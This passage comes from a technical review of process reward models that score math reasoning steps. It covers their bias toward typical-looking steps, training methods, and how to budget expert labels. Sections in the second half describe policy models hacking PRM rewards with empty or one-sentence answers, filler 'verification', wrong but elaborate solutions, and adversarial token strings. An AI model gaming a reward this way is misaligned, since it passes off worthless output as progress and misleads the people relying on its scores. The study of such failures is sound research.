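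*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) combines the two for software that judges whether an image matches a description. Each item pairs an image that fits the description with a typical-looking one that doesn't, and six people judged 900 of these pairs to confirm that the right choice was clear. An equivalent test for reasoning would pair an odd but valid step with a standard-looking invalid one. Nobody seems to have built one for PRMs, so the evidence below is less direct.

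### A bias towards "correct"

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, attribute part of the problem to the training labels. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct but only 14.2% of the traces are, because one wrong step makes the whole trace incorrect. The usual loss treats each step separately, so a PRM that can't tell the steps apart minimizes the loss by scoring every step 0.73, which amounts to accepting them all.

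Many PRMs do tend to mistake typical-looking steps for correct ones. The table shows results on PRMBench, which Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built by having GPT-4o insert particular kinds of error into correct solutions from PRM800K. The last column is the average of the other two.

| Scorer | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 58.4% |
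| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 63.0% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 82.9% | 58.2% | 70.6% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 63.1% |

GenPRM errs the other way and rejects nearly half of the correct steps. Its average is almost the same as that of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, so the two may be about equally good at telling steps apart and differ mainly in how strict they are. Song and colleagues list a PRM from Skywork that is stricter still, accepting 30.1% of correct steps and catching 79.7% of wrong ones. (Those figures are doubtful, because the overall score beside them is 36.2, while the paper's main results give the same PRM 65.1.)

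The imbalance in the labels can explain why a PRM scores steps too high, but that is a different fault from mistaking typical steps for correct ones. A stricter threshold will help if all the scores are too high, but no threshold can fix a PRM that ranks familiar-looking wrong steps above unusual correct ones.

PRMBench also uses a broad definition of "wrong". Roughly 28% of its wrong steps are redundant or circular, and by the benchmark's definition a redundant step doesn't affect correctness. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores 49.0 and 55.1 on these two categories, where random guessing gets 50. Some of the 69% of wrong steps it accepts are therefore unnecessary rather than false.

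Two other categories come closer to testing typicality. One contains plain false statements, and the other statements that GPT-4o altered subtly so that they still appear correct. A PRM that relied on how typical a step looks should score much lower on the disguised errors. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 71.8 on the plain errors and 69.1 on the disguised ones. People scored 84.8 and 82.1, also a gap of 2.7 points. The PRM's best score, 78.5, was on false statements made with great confidence. The disguises may not have been very good, but these results suggest that this PRM misses many errors for reasons other than how typical they look.

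### Training on pairs of steps

Agrawal and colleagues' method, PRISM, trains a PRM to rank steps instead of labelling them one at a time. Each training example has a correct and an incorrect continuation of the same partial trace. If their scores are $r^+$ and $r^-$, the *contrastive loss* is

$$-\log\sigma(r^+-r^-),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

For example, after step 1 of the 16/64 trace, the correct continuation could be "dividing both numbers by 16 gives 1/4" and the incorrect one "cancelling the 6s leaves 1/4". Every pair contains one step of each kind, so a PRM cannot lower its loss by favouring "correct" in general. Scoring both steps 0.73 gives the same loss, 0.69, as scoring both 0.27.

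The contrastive loss also penalizes near misses less than the usual loss does. If the correct step scores 0.85 and the incorrect one 0.80, it only widens the gap, whereas the usual loss would push the incorrect step's score hard towards zero. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this could also lower the scores of correct steps that share most of their reasoning with the incorrect one.

PRM800K supplies about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, PRISM takes a later step from the same trace and treats it as an incorrect continuation at an earlier point. For example, in a sound solution to the 16/64 problem, "1 divided by 4 is 0.25" is true but comes too early if it directly follows step 1. These *look-ahead negatives* bring the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels. Training starts with pairs that the PRM already separates widely, then moves to pairs with a narrower gap.

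Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the method had these effects on PRMBench:

| Training | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original PRM) | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Usual loss, with look-ahead negatives | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Contrastive loss, without look-ahead negatives | 60.6% | 7.2% |
| PRISM (contrastive loss with look-ahead negatives) | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The look-ahead negatives made little difference under the usual loss but a large difference under the contrastive loss. PRISM also rejects three times as many correct steps. An average PRMBench trace has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong, so PRISM catches about half a wrong step more per trace and rejects about one more correct step. Agrawal and colleagues accept this because they expect missed errors to do more harm than rejected correct steps when a PRM guides selection. They also report a better balance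 between the two kinds of mistake across thresholds, so the ranking itself seems to have improved on PRMBench.

The improvement is much harder to see on ProcessBench, where models made the mistakes on their own, though PRISM did become stricter. On the OlympiadBench problems, the share of errors it located rose from 54.6% to 58.5%, but the share of error-free traces it passed fell from 85.5% to 72.6%. Its combined score fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on these problems and rose slightly on grade-school problems, from 81.8 to 82.4.

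It is also unclear whether PRISM fixes a preference for typical-looking steps. It discards pairs that the PRM ranks in the wrong order, because they are too hard to learn from reliably. This removes pairs in which a familiar-looking wrong step outscores a correct alternative, the kind of example that could correct the preference. The look-ahead negatives also penalise true statements for appearing early, which might teach a PRM to reject expert reasoning that skips obvious steps.

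### Rewording a trace and corrupting it

Changing one thing about a trace and scoring it again tests more directly what a PRM responds to. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Under Attack*, using GPT-4o to alter traces from ProcessBench and two PRMs to score them. Four kinds of change left the reasoning intact, and four others corrupted it or broke its connection to the question. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

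| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork PRM (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swapping the question for another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Changing the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Inserting a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |

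Rewording hardly changes either PRM's scores, and swapping the question changes them less than it should. In one example, the trace calculates how far a man walks to work each week, while the question asks for the length of a rope.

Tiwari and colleagues' description of this test conflicts with their averages. They write in the main text that Qwen's PRM mostly keeps its high scores after the swap, while Skywork's scores typically fall by about 0.8, but on average Qwen's scores fall more. It is therefore uncertain which PRM has the bigger problem, though an average drop of 0.2 or 0.3 is small when the solution answers a different question.

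Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs work as "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". The first half of the table counts against this, because rewording should change the scores if they depend mainly on style. But GPT-4o's rewordings were probably as fluent as the originals, so the test can't show whether a clumsy but correct trace would score lower.

Changing the numbers in the question gives stronger evidence against the phrase. The trace stayed the same word for word, yet the score from Qwen's PRM fell by 0.85. A scorer that measured only the trace's fluency would have given it the same score both times. More likely, this PRM checks whether steps agree with each other and with the numbers in the question, and is worse at checking whether they answer the question. Even this explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because swapping the whole question usually changes the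 numbers too.

Skywork's PRM may also react little to false assumptions because it estimates the chance of reaching the right answer. The researchers used its score for the last step. In one of their examples, the inserted text assumes that two numbers are greater than 20, and the calculation is then supposed to continue. If such an assumption doesn't affect the answer, a score that predicts success should stay high. Rollout labels have the same limitation, since they also measure whether a step leads to the right answer rather than whether it is valid.

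These tests show gaps in what PRMs check, but they don't show that a typical style earns a high score. Tiwari and colleagues have better evidence of that from training a model to maximise PRM scores, which is a much harder test of a PRM.

### Correct solutions that look unusual

There is little evidence on the second error. Most of it concerns whole solutions, and none of the studies here isolates valid but unconventional steps.

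PRMBench includes 165 alternative correct solutions, written by the reasoning model QwQ. PRMs score 95.3 on them on average, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores 99.7, and people score 96.2. High scores are only weakly reassuring because the test contains no wrong steps, so a scorer that always answers "correct" would pass. One PRM that catches only 13% of wrong steps scores 99.8. The solutions also differ from the reference solutions but aren't necessarily unusual. PRISM still scored 98.7 after its last round of training, which suggests that its extra strictness mostly affects steps outside this set.

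In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a much more worrying pattern in research-level mathematics. For each problem, they had one correct solution by the expert who wrote the problem, four correct solutions by language models and five incorrect solutions. Two reward models built for mathematics scored the expert's solution above the average score of the five incorrect ones on just 0% and 1.6% of problems.

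Those two figures are weaker evidence about unusual solutions than they seem. The same reward models usually gave correct solutions a lower average score than incorrect ones, whoever wrote them, so the models were failing at the task altogether.

The results for AI judges are more informative, because the judges could generally recognise correct solutions. They gave correct solutions a higher average score than incorrect ones on 76% to 86% of problems, but they scored the expert's solution above the incorrect solutions' average on only 47% to 67%. Some of that difference is expected, because one solution's score varies more than an average of several. Comparing individual solutions avoids this problem. One judge, Qwen3-30B, gave above-average scores to 46% of the experts' solutions and 53% of the incorrect ones.

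Son and colleagues attribute the lost marks to style, since experts often write tersely and rely on intuition, while judges can be swayed by length and standard formatting. But a terse solution may still follow a conventional method. The judges were also told that partial or high-level arguments were insufficient, so some of the lost marks may have been for missing steps.

The experts' solutions contained information that the judges undervalued. Son and colleagues gave each solution to a model as a worked example and measured how often the model then solved closely related problems with known answers. The expert's solution helped the model more often than the average incorrect one on 74% to 86% of problems. This method depends less on how a solution looks, but it needs related problems that someone has already solved.

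*QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of AI judges on university-level proofs, has examples of both errors. Some of its problems ask for a proof of a false statement. In one case, a model refuted the statement with a valid counterexample, and a judge accepted the mathematics but deducted marks because the problem had asked for a proof. In another, models "proved" a false statement in algebra by inventing properties the objects don't have. Human graders gave these proofs zero, while nearly every leading AI judge gave them 0.9 out of 1. The judges seem to have rewarded answers in the expected form, although the first case is partly about whether the model followed instructions.

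Accepting a plausible error may be the more common of the two mistakes. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports 17 disagreements between a cheap proof checker and GPT-5.4, and the cheap checker was wrong in 13. In ten of those, it accepted a proof that left out an important step, though the proof's approach could usually have worked. It rejected a valid argument in only two, because the proof reused a line of reasoning without spelling out the analogy. These are small numbers from a single checker.

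### Do judges and raters prefer familiar text?

If AI judges prefer familiar text, PRMs trained on their labels could learn the same preference. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that AI judges give higher ratings than human raters do to text with low *perplexity* (text they can easily predict). This held whether or not the judge had written the text, so a model's apparent preference for its own writing may be a preference for familiar text.

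Two later studies suggest some caution. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* points out that a judge may favour its own answer simply because it can't tell which answer is right. When the paper allowed for this, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant, though these accounted for most of the effect.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of small models through training, as both writers and judges of short stories. Training made the models' own stories more predictable, but no trained judge's preference for the more predictable of two stories grew by as much as one percentage point. The upper bound was about five points for the pairs that differed most. The study concerns changes during training, so the judges could have had such a preference from the start.

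Nik Khah and Bahreini also tried to create pairs of stories that were equally good but differed in predictability, and failed. Three of the eight less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic, while one of the eight more predictable stories was weak. Reading blind, the two researchers preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs. The same difficulty probably applies to reasoning. An unusual step is often a mistake, so a PRM that marks down unusual steps may be using a reasonable prior. A fair test therefore needs unusual steps that experts have confirmed to be correct.

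Human raters have a similar preference. According to *Verbalized Sampling*, which studies why chatbots give repetitive answers, annotators systematically favour familiar text. Analytics Vidhya's summary of the research puts the effect at about 17% to 19% among equally correct answers, in a set of nearly 7,000 pairs. It also gives the researchers' model of a rating:

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

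Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the reward that answer $y$ to prompt $x$ deserves, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a reference language model assigns to that answer, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias.

This one formula would produce both errors if applied to steps. Suppose a correct step should score 1 and a wrong one 0, but the wrong step is a thousand times as probable. The formula then adds $6.9\alpha$ more to the wrong step's score than to the correct one's. The correct step still scores higher with $\alpha=0.1$, but the wrong step does with $\alpha=0.2$. Nobody seems to have measured $\alpha$ for step labels. It may well be smaller for steps than for chatbot answers, because a rater choosing between two equally correct answers has little besides typicality to judge by, while an expert judging a step can check the algebra.

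Labelling rules can penalise unfamiliar steps even when the labellers have no preference for familiar ones. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of graded model-written proofs, required judges to mark a proof as incorrect if it cited an "unpopular" theorem that they couldn't immediately find online. The rule is sensible because language models do invent theorems. But a model trained on these grades could learn to reject proofs that cite real but little-known theorems, and a test set graded by the same rule would count those rejections as correct.

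## What happens when models are selected or trained on these scores?

A PRM can accurately score most of the traces that a model normally writes and still be a bad target for best-of-N selection or training. Both favour high-scoring traces, so they favour the ones that the PRM overrates, even if those were rare to begin with.

### A ceiling on best-of-N

Agrawal and colleagues work out the simplest case. A share $p$ of a model's traces is correct, and a scorer accepts or rejects each trace. It accepts every correct trace, but also a share $\alpha$ of the incorrect ones (its *false-positive rate*). With enough samples, some traces will pass, and the selector can't tell them apart. The one it picks is correct with probability

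$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,\alpha}$$

With $p=0.3$, the share of accepted traces that are correct is 46% if $\alpha=0.5$ and 81% if $\alpha=0.1$. Drawing more samples doesn't raise this share, because accepted wrong traces and accepted correct ones increase in the same proportion.

Rejecting correct traces does less harm. If a scorer rejects half of them but never accepts a wrong one, best-of-N is right 57% of the time with four samples and 94% with 16 (again with $p=0.3$), and it approaches 100% as the number grows. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that such misses only slow the search. But that is true only if $\alpha$ is zero. If the scorer misses a share $\beta$ of the correct traces, their equations give a ceiling of

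$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\beta}}$$

so missing half of the correct traces is as bad as doubling the false-positive rate. At $\alpha=0.1$ it lowers the ceiling from 81% to 68%.

This lets us check whether PRISM's extra strictness is worthwhile. Suppose each faulty trace has one wrong step, a PRM accepts a trace only if it accepts every step, and its mistakes are independent across steps. With PRMBench's step-level rates and $p=0.3$, the ceiling rises from 37% for the original PRM to 44% for PRISM. On the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench, if every error the PRM failed to locate counts as accepted, the ceiling falls slightly, from 45% to 43%. So PRISM's benefit for selection depends a lot on which benchmark better resembles the traces in use.

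Real PRMs give graded scores, which can make matters worse. As N grows, the selector picks from a narrower band of top scores, and accuracy can fall if wrong traces are common there. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) shows this happening. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem test set. The "conditional" model is the paper's own PRM, trained with different amounts of information about where faulty traces first go wrong.

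| How the answer was chosen | N = 8 | N = 32 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 46.2 | 45.2 | 44.8 |
| Conventional PRM | 54.2 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| Conditional, outcome labels only | 47.0 | 41.6 | 38.2 |
| Conditional, first errors for 10% of faulty traces | 52.4 | 50.6 | 47.6 |
| Conditional, first errors for all faulty traces | 53.0 | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| Perfect choice | 73.8 | 84.6 | 90.2 |

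With outcome labels only, 16 times as many samples cost almost nine points. Zhang and colleagues emphasise how much the first 10% of the step-level information helps. At N = 8 it does provide nearly all of the benefit (5.4 of 6.0 points), but at N = 128 it provides only about half (9.4 of 18.4). A test with few samples can therefore make a small set of step labels look more adequate than it is. (The first errors here came from rollout labels, so the experiment doesn't show what expert labels would add.)

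### How training amplifies an overrated step

Selection can only choose among traces that the model happens to write, whereas training changes what it writes. In a standard form of reinforcement learning, the model earns the score $r(y)$ for a step $y$ and pays a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. Its probability of writing the step then tends towards

$$\pi^*(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

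where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the original probability and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model writes a certain correct step 50% of the time, and the PRM scores it 0.7. It writes a certain wrong step 1% of the time, and the PRM scores that one 0.9. With $\lambda=0.05$, training multiplies the odds of the wrong step against the correct one by $e^4$, or about 55, which makes the wrong step slightly more likely. A test on the model's ordinary traces would have met that step only once in a hundred tries, so the PRM's average accuracy would have looked fine.

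Agrawal and colleagues also trained a small model (Qwen2.5-1.5B) separately on PRISM's scores and on those of the PRM that PRISM started from. PRISM led to much higher accuracy on grade-school problems (42.5% against 31.2%), slightly higher accuracy on MATH-500 (15.8% against 14.2%) and slightly lower accuracy on two other problem sets. The comparison doesn't include the model's accuracy before training, so it doesn't show whether training on PRISM's scores improved the model.

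### High scores without solutions

Tiwari and colleagues reported the clearest failures when they used PRM scores as the only reward. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME 2024, a hard high-school competition, once with a PRM from Skywork and once with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

With Skywork's PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never rose above 3% to 4%. The model learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. With Qwen's PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model answered every problem with a one-sentence statement that it would solve the problem step by step, which contains no errors for this PRM to find.

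To measure how much of the Skywork gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained model attempt new problems, then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. The trained model's solutions averaged 0.641 before rewording and 0.472 after, compared with 0.246 for the untrained model's. The drop of 0.169 is 43% of the total gain of 0.395, so they attribute that share to style. This is better evidence that a PRM can reward a typical style than their earlier rewording test, which hardly changed the scores of ordinary traces. Training seems to have produced phrasings that this PRM scores highly and that ordinary traces seldom contain.

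The other 57% remained after rewording, but it probably doesn't reflect better reasoning either, because accuracy stayed near zero. The experiment is also an unusually hard test for a PRM, since a model this small solves almost no AIME problems and so produced few correct solutions for any reward to reinforce.

Tiwari and colleagues also attacked the PRMs directly by searching for 100-token strings that raise the scores of flawed solutions. Against Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, a string of mostly connecting words such as "therefore" and "thus" raised the average score on eight new solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. The same attack raised scores from Skywork's larger PRM by only 0.06 and slightly lowered scores from Qwen's. But Qwen's PRM is also the one that gave a perfect score to a one-sentence answer, so resistance to this attack is weak evidence of how reliable a PRM will be in training.

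### A PRM trained without labels was harder to exploit

Gadetsky and colleagues had more success with uPRM, their PRM trained without labels. They used it to train three models on the harder problems in MATH, and compared it with a supervised version trained on human step labels and with a reward for correct final answers. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Model in training | Correct answers as reward | Supervised twin | uPRM |
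|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 45.8, hacked later | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | hacked within 50 iterations | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | hacked at about iteration 30 | 48.6, hacked at about iteration 100 |

Any accuracy figure for a hacked run comes from the last version saved before the collapse. To get that accuracy in practice, someone would have to notice the collapse and go back to that version. Both Qwen2.5-Math models completed all 532 training iterations on uPRM's scores with no sign of hacking.

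The two PRMs also failed differently. Models trained on the twin's scores ended up writing nothing, or little more than line breaks, which the twin scored at about 0.65. Qwen2.5-7B, trained on uPRM's scores, wrote one correct opening step and stopped. For example, when asked to solve |2*n* − 7| = 3, it set up the two cases but didn't solve them, and uPRM scored this at 0.99.

uPRM and its twin differ in both their labels and their training method, so Gadetsky and colleagues built a third PRM with uPRM's labels and the twin's method. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on this PRM's scores, it stopped giving empty answers but exploited the PRM in another way, by packing a whole solution into one long step. The labels therefore seem to matter more than the method, at least for preventing empty answers, but why uPRM's labels have this effect is unknown.

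uPRM is worse than good supervised PRMs at locating errors, and yet it was the safer reward here. Accuracy on a benchmark like ProcessBench is therefore a poor guide to how a PRM will behave in training. ProcessBench contains no blank or unfinished solutions, for instance, so a PRM that scores them highly loses nothing there.

### Scoring a trace by its worst step

All of these uPRM experiments used PURE, a training method from 2025 that values a trace by (roughly) its lowest step score. Adding up the step scores would reward a model for writing more steps, and averaging them lets good-looking filler hide a bad step. If a trace has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, adding $m$ steps with an average of $\bar u$ changes the overall average by

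$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar u-\bar r)$$

Adding five filler steps that score 0.95 to five steps that average 0.60 would raise the average score by 0.175. The lowest score can't rise when a model only adds steps.

Shihab and Afrin (2026) compared average scoring with worst-step scoring in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*. They took correct solutions to grade-school problems, changed the final answer to a wrong one, and searched for edits that nevertheless raised the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They found 44 such edits with average scoring, the worst of which raised the score by 0.294, and one with worst-step scoring. On harder problems from MATH-500, they found 41 edits with average scoring and 19 with worst-step scoring, but the largest gain was 0.232 with average scoring and only 0.020 with worst-step scoring. The edits typically added a few confident sentences "verifying"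 the wrong answer, though a control experiment showed that filler with no content also raised the score.

Worst-step scoring favours short traces because they have fewer steps that could score low. This probably helps explain why the models that exploited uPRM and its twin wrote so little. Tiwari and colleagues also used the lowest step score with Qwen's PRM, and their model ended up writing just one sentence.

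### Rewards that add up to the chance of success

Zhang, Shan and colleagues take another approach to filler. Their *conditional reward model* (CRM) estimates $h(t)$, the risk that a trace that has been sound so far goes irrecoverably wrong at step $t$ (the earlier $\lambda_t$, now estimated from the text). The reward for a step is

$$r_t=\log\bigl(1-h(t)\bigr),\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t=\log\prod_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(1-h(t)\bigr)$$

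so the rewards for all $T$ steps add up to the logarithm of the estimated chance that the whole trace is sound. If the risks are 0.02, 0.30 and 0.05, the rewards are −0.02, −0.36 and −0.05, and the trace has an estimated 65% chance of success. No step can earn more than zero, so repetition gains nothing.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards. These are the averages on the same three benchmarks that Gadetsky and colleagues used:

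| Reward | Without checked answers | With checked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional PRM | 46.8 | – |
| PURE | 47.8 | 54.6 |
| CRM | 52.4 | 55.2 |
| Checked answers only | – | 50.9 |

When the model was trained with the conventional PRM, its answers grew long and repetitive, and its score rose while its accuracy fell. When it was trained with CRM, its accuracy on MATH-500 kept improving. CRM's largest lead was on AIME 2024 (43.3% compared with 26.6% for PURE), but that is a difference of five problems.

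These results are promising, although they come from one policy model. A model could also exploit the formula by stopping early, since a shorter trace has fewer chances to lose reward and an empty one loses none. Zhang and colleagues' model didn't do this, but the uPRM results suggest that the outcome can depend on which model is trained.

### Adding checked answers

Where a program can check the final answer, adding that check to the reward is a natural safeguard, because empty text then loses part of the reward. In the table above, this raised PURE's average by almost seven points. But when Gadetsky and colleagues added checked answers for 10% of the training problems, all three models still learned to exploit the supervised twin, and one did so earlier than without the checks.

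How step scores are combined with the outcome reward seems to matter. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) tested this on problems with images. Adding the average step score to the outcome reward gave lower accuracy than the outcome reward alone, and the model's solutions became shorter. The paper suggests that its process reward model had learned to score late steps low because its training labels mark every step after an error as wrong.

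Its alternative uses the PRM only to reduce the reward for correct answers. A wrong answer earns 0. A correct one earns 1, or 0.5 if the PRM's score falls by 30% or more from one step to the next. A fall from 0.9 to 0.5, for example, would halve the reward. Average accuracy improved by 6.8% relative to the starting model, compared with 3.1% for the outcome reward alone. Giving such answers no reward worked less well, probably because the PRM sometimes gives sound steps low scores.

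This arrangement limits the harm a PRM can do because a wrong answer earns no reward, whatever its PRM score. But it also limits what a model can learn from the PRM. A trace that reaches 1/4 by cancelling the 6s in 16/64 still earns the full reward if the PRM doesn't flag the mistake. The method also needs an answer key.

### Rewarding the most common answer

One substitute for an answer key is to sample many attempts at each problem from the model and reward those that agree with the most common answer. This rewards the typical answer directly. It works when the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong answer, and harms the model otherwise.

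Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various others the rest of the time. With enough attempts, the wrong answer wins the vote and earns the reward. With $\lambda=1$ in the formula for trained behaviour, one round of training raises its share to 64% and lowers the right answer's share to 18%, which widens its lead in the next vote. If the 30% and 40% had been swapped, the same process would have reinforced the right answer.

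If problems didn't influence one another, repeated training of this kind would therefore push a model's accuracy towards that of its majority vote. In Zhang and colleagues' best-of-N results, the vote was right on about 45% of the MATH-500 problems, and it got slightly worse as the number of samples rose from 8 to 128. With 128 samples, at least one solution was right on 90% of the problems. On about half of the problems, the model could reach the right answer, but a majority reward would have trained it away from that answer. In practice, learning on one problem affects others, so the result could be better or worse.

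As with outcome labels, the steps don't count, so a trace that cancels the 6s and a sound derivation vote for each other.

### Stress tests and what they can promise

Another remedy is to look for exploits before training and teach the PRM to reject them. Shihab and Afrin sorted their edits into an *archive* of 25 categories (five kinds of edit at five sizes) and kept the most damaging example in each. They then fine-tuned Qwen's PRM on 20 exploits from one half of the problems and attacked it again on the other half. Exploits had worked on 8 of 54 problems before fine-tuning and worked on 2 to 4 afterwards, depending on the run. The largest gain in score fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212.

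Fine-tuning on randomly chosen exploits worked at least as well as fine-tuning on the archive, so the archive wasn't what made the repair work. Its purpose is to show which kinds of attack someone has already tried. Even this can be falsely reassuring, because the remaining categories can be severe no matter how many have been repaired. In a simulation where the severity of every category was known, repairing 96% of the categories still left one that was 62% as severe as the worst category had been before the repair.

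Every exploit in the repair experiment was a wrong answer followed by filler presented as verification. The repaired PRM may be no safer against other kinds of exploit, and Shihab and Afrin have not yet used it to train a model.

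## How should the few expert labels be spent?

Repairing a PRM and checking whether the repair worked both require labels. A team with a few hundred expert labels can train the scorer on them, use them to choose a prior and its strength, or keep them for an audit that estimates how often the steps are correct.

Labels that have served for training or tuning can't also give an unbiased audit. A scorer that has memorised its 400 training labels agrees with the experts on all 400 steps, so an audit on those steps would find no errors, however bad the scorer is on new ones. Tuning causes a milder version of the same problem. If a team tries 20 priors that are all really 80% accurate and tests each on 100 labels, the best will look about 87% accurate by luck. (The effect is smaller if the priors make similar mistakes, as they probably would.)

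*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) offers a partial solution to this problem. A team could divide its labels into five parts, train five scorers on four parts each, and measure each scorer's errors on the part left out of its training. Every label is then used for both training and measuring errors, but never for the same scorer. This gave consistently more precise results than setting some labels aside for training. The method doesn't protect against choices people make after looking at all the labels.

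Choosing the prior usually needs the fewest new labels, because most of the information comes from other subjects. Deciding whether to spend labels on training or auditing is harder.

### Training on the steps the scorer doubts

*Active labelling* requests labels only where the scorer is unsure, because a label teaches little if the scorer would have predicted it anyway. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, apply this to PRMs with a method called ActPRM. It puts many scoring heads on one language model and computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their scores for each step. A trace gets labels if, at any step up to the first predicted error,

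$$\max(\mu,\,1-\mu)<0.95\quad\text{or}\quad\sigma>0.005$$

The first condition selects steps where the heads' average prediction is uncertain, and the second selects steps where their predictions differ. ActPRM does not label or train on the other traces.

On a pool of 100,000 traces, ActPRM scored 67.3 on ProcessBench with half the labels, the same score as training on all of them. Training on a randomly selected half scored 3.3 points lower. Duan and colleagues tried 12 pairs of thresholds and highlighted the one with the best ProcessBench score, so they used the same expert labels to help choose the rule and to test it. This probably matters little here, because most of the 12 pairs beat random selection.

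ActPRM then selected 563,000 of about 1.06 million new traces for labelling. The resulting PRM scored 75.0, compared with 73.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, at an estimated 6% of the labelling cost. Most of that saving came from the labelling method rather than active selection, because Qwen's labels required rollouts, whereas ActPRM's came from a single check by QwQ-32B. By the paper's cost formulas, checking every trace once would have cost about 11% as much as Qwen's labels, so selection only reduced the cost from about 11% to 6%.

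No experts labelled anything for ActPRM, so its savings may not carry over to expert labels. It also misses wrong steps that the scorer confidently accepts. If every head gives a score near 0.99 to the step that cancels the 6s in 16/64, the trace meets neither condition for labelling and nobody checks it. The heads share one language model, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. ActPRM skipped about 499,000 traces in the larger pool. If 2% of them contained such an error, about 10,000 faulty traces would go unchecked.

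*OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tried to address this blind spot with active labelling. Its verifier checks each solution several times, and human experts label the solutions on which its verdicts agree least. If five of eight checks put the first error at step 3, two find no error and one puts it at step 4, the consistency is 5/8. The experts also label a small share of the solutions with consistent verdicts, in case the verifier is overconfident.

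The project collected more than 40,000 expert annotations over several rounds. On its own test set, the verifier gave exactly the right verdict on 71.9% of solutions, up from 61.7% for the starting model. The main comparison has no verifier trained on randomly chosen solutions, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing uncertain ones.

### Correcting the scorer's average

Labels for an audit should be a random sample, but the audit doesn't have to ignore the scorer. The true share of correct steps equals the scorer's average plus the average gap between the truth and the score. The first part costs almost nothing to compute for every step, so experts are needed only for the second. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this into a general method. If $s_i$ is the score of step $i$ and $y_j$ is the expert label of sampled step $j$,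 the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-s_j)$$

with $N$ steps in total and $n$ labels. If the scorer is too lenient, its leniency raises the first term and lowers the second by the same amount on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased even with a bad scorer, provided that the labelled steps are a random sample and played no part in training the scorer.

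Suppose a scorer averages 0.90 over all steps, and 400 expert labels show an average gap of −0.15. The estimate is then 0.75. Its precision depends on how much the gap varies from step to step, because when $N$ is large

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y-s)}{n}$$

Without the scorer, the variance would be $\operatorname{Var}(y)/n$, where $\operatorname{Var}(y)$ is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.3, its variance is 0.09, so each label gives as much precision as 2.1 labels would without the scorer. The 95% interval is then 0.72 to 0.78, instead of 0.71 to 0.79.

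A standard deviation of 0.2 would make each label worth 4.7, but a scorer this lenient can't achieve it. If no score exceeds 1 and the overall average is 0.90, the wrong steps must score at least 0.60 on average, and that alone keeps the standard deviation above 0.25.

A constant prior that scores every step 0.73 provides no gain, because the gap between label and score varies exactly as much as the labels do, and the 0.73 cancels out of the estimate. Base rates by subject do only slightly better. In the earlier empirical Bayes example, the labels had a variance of 0.188 within subjects, and the true rates had a variance of 0.0094 between subjects. With a prior set to each subject's exact rate, each label would count as about 1.05 labels, so 400 labels would give about the same precision as 420 without it.

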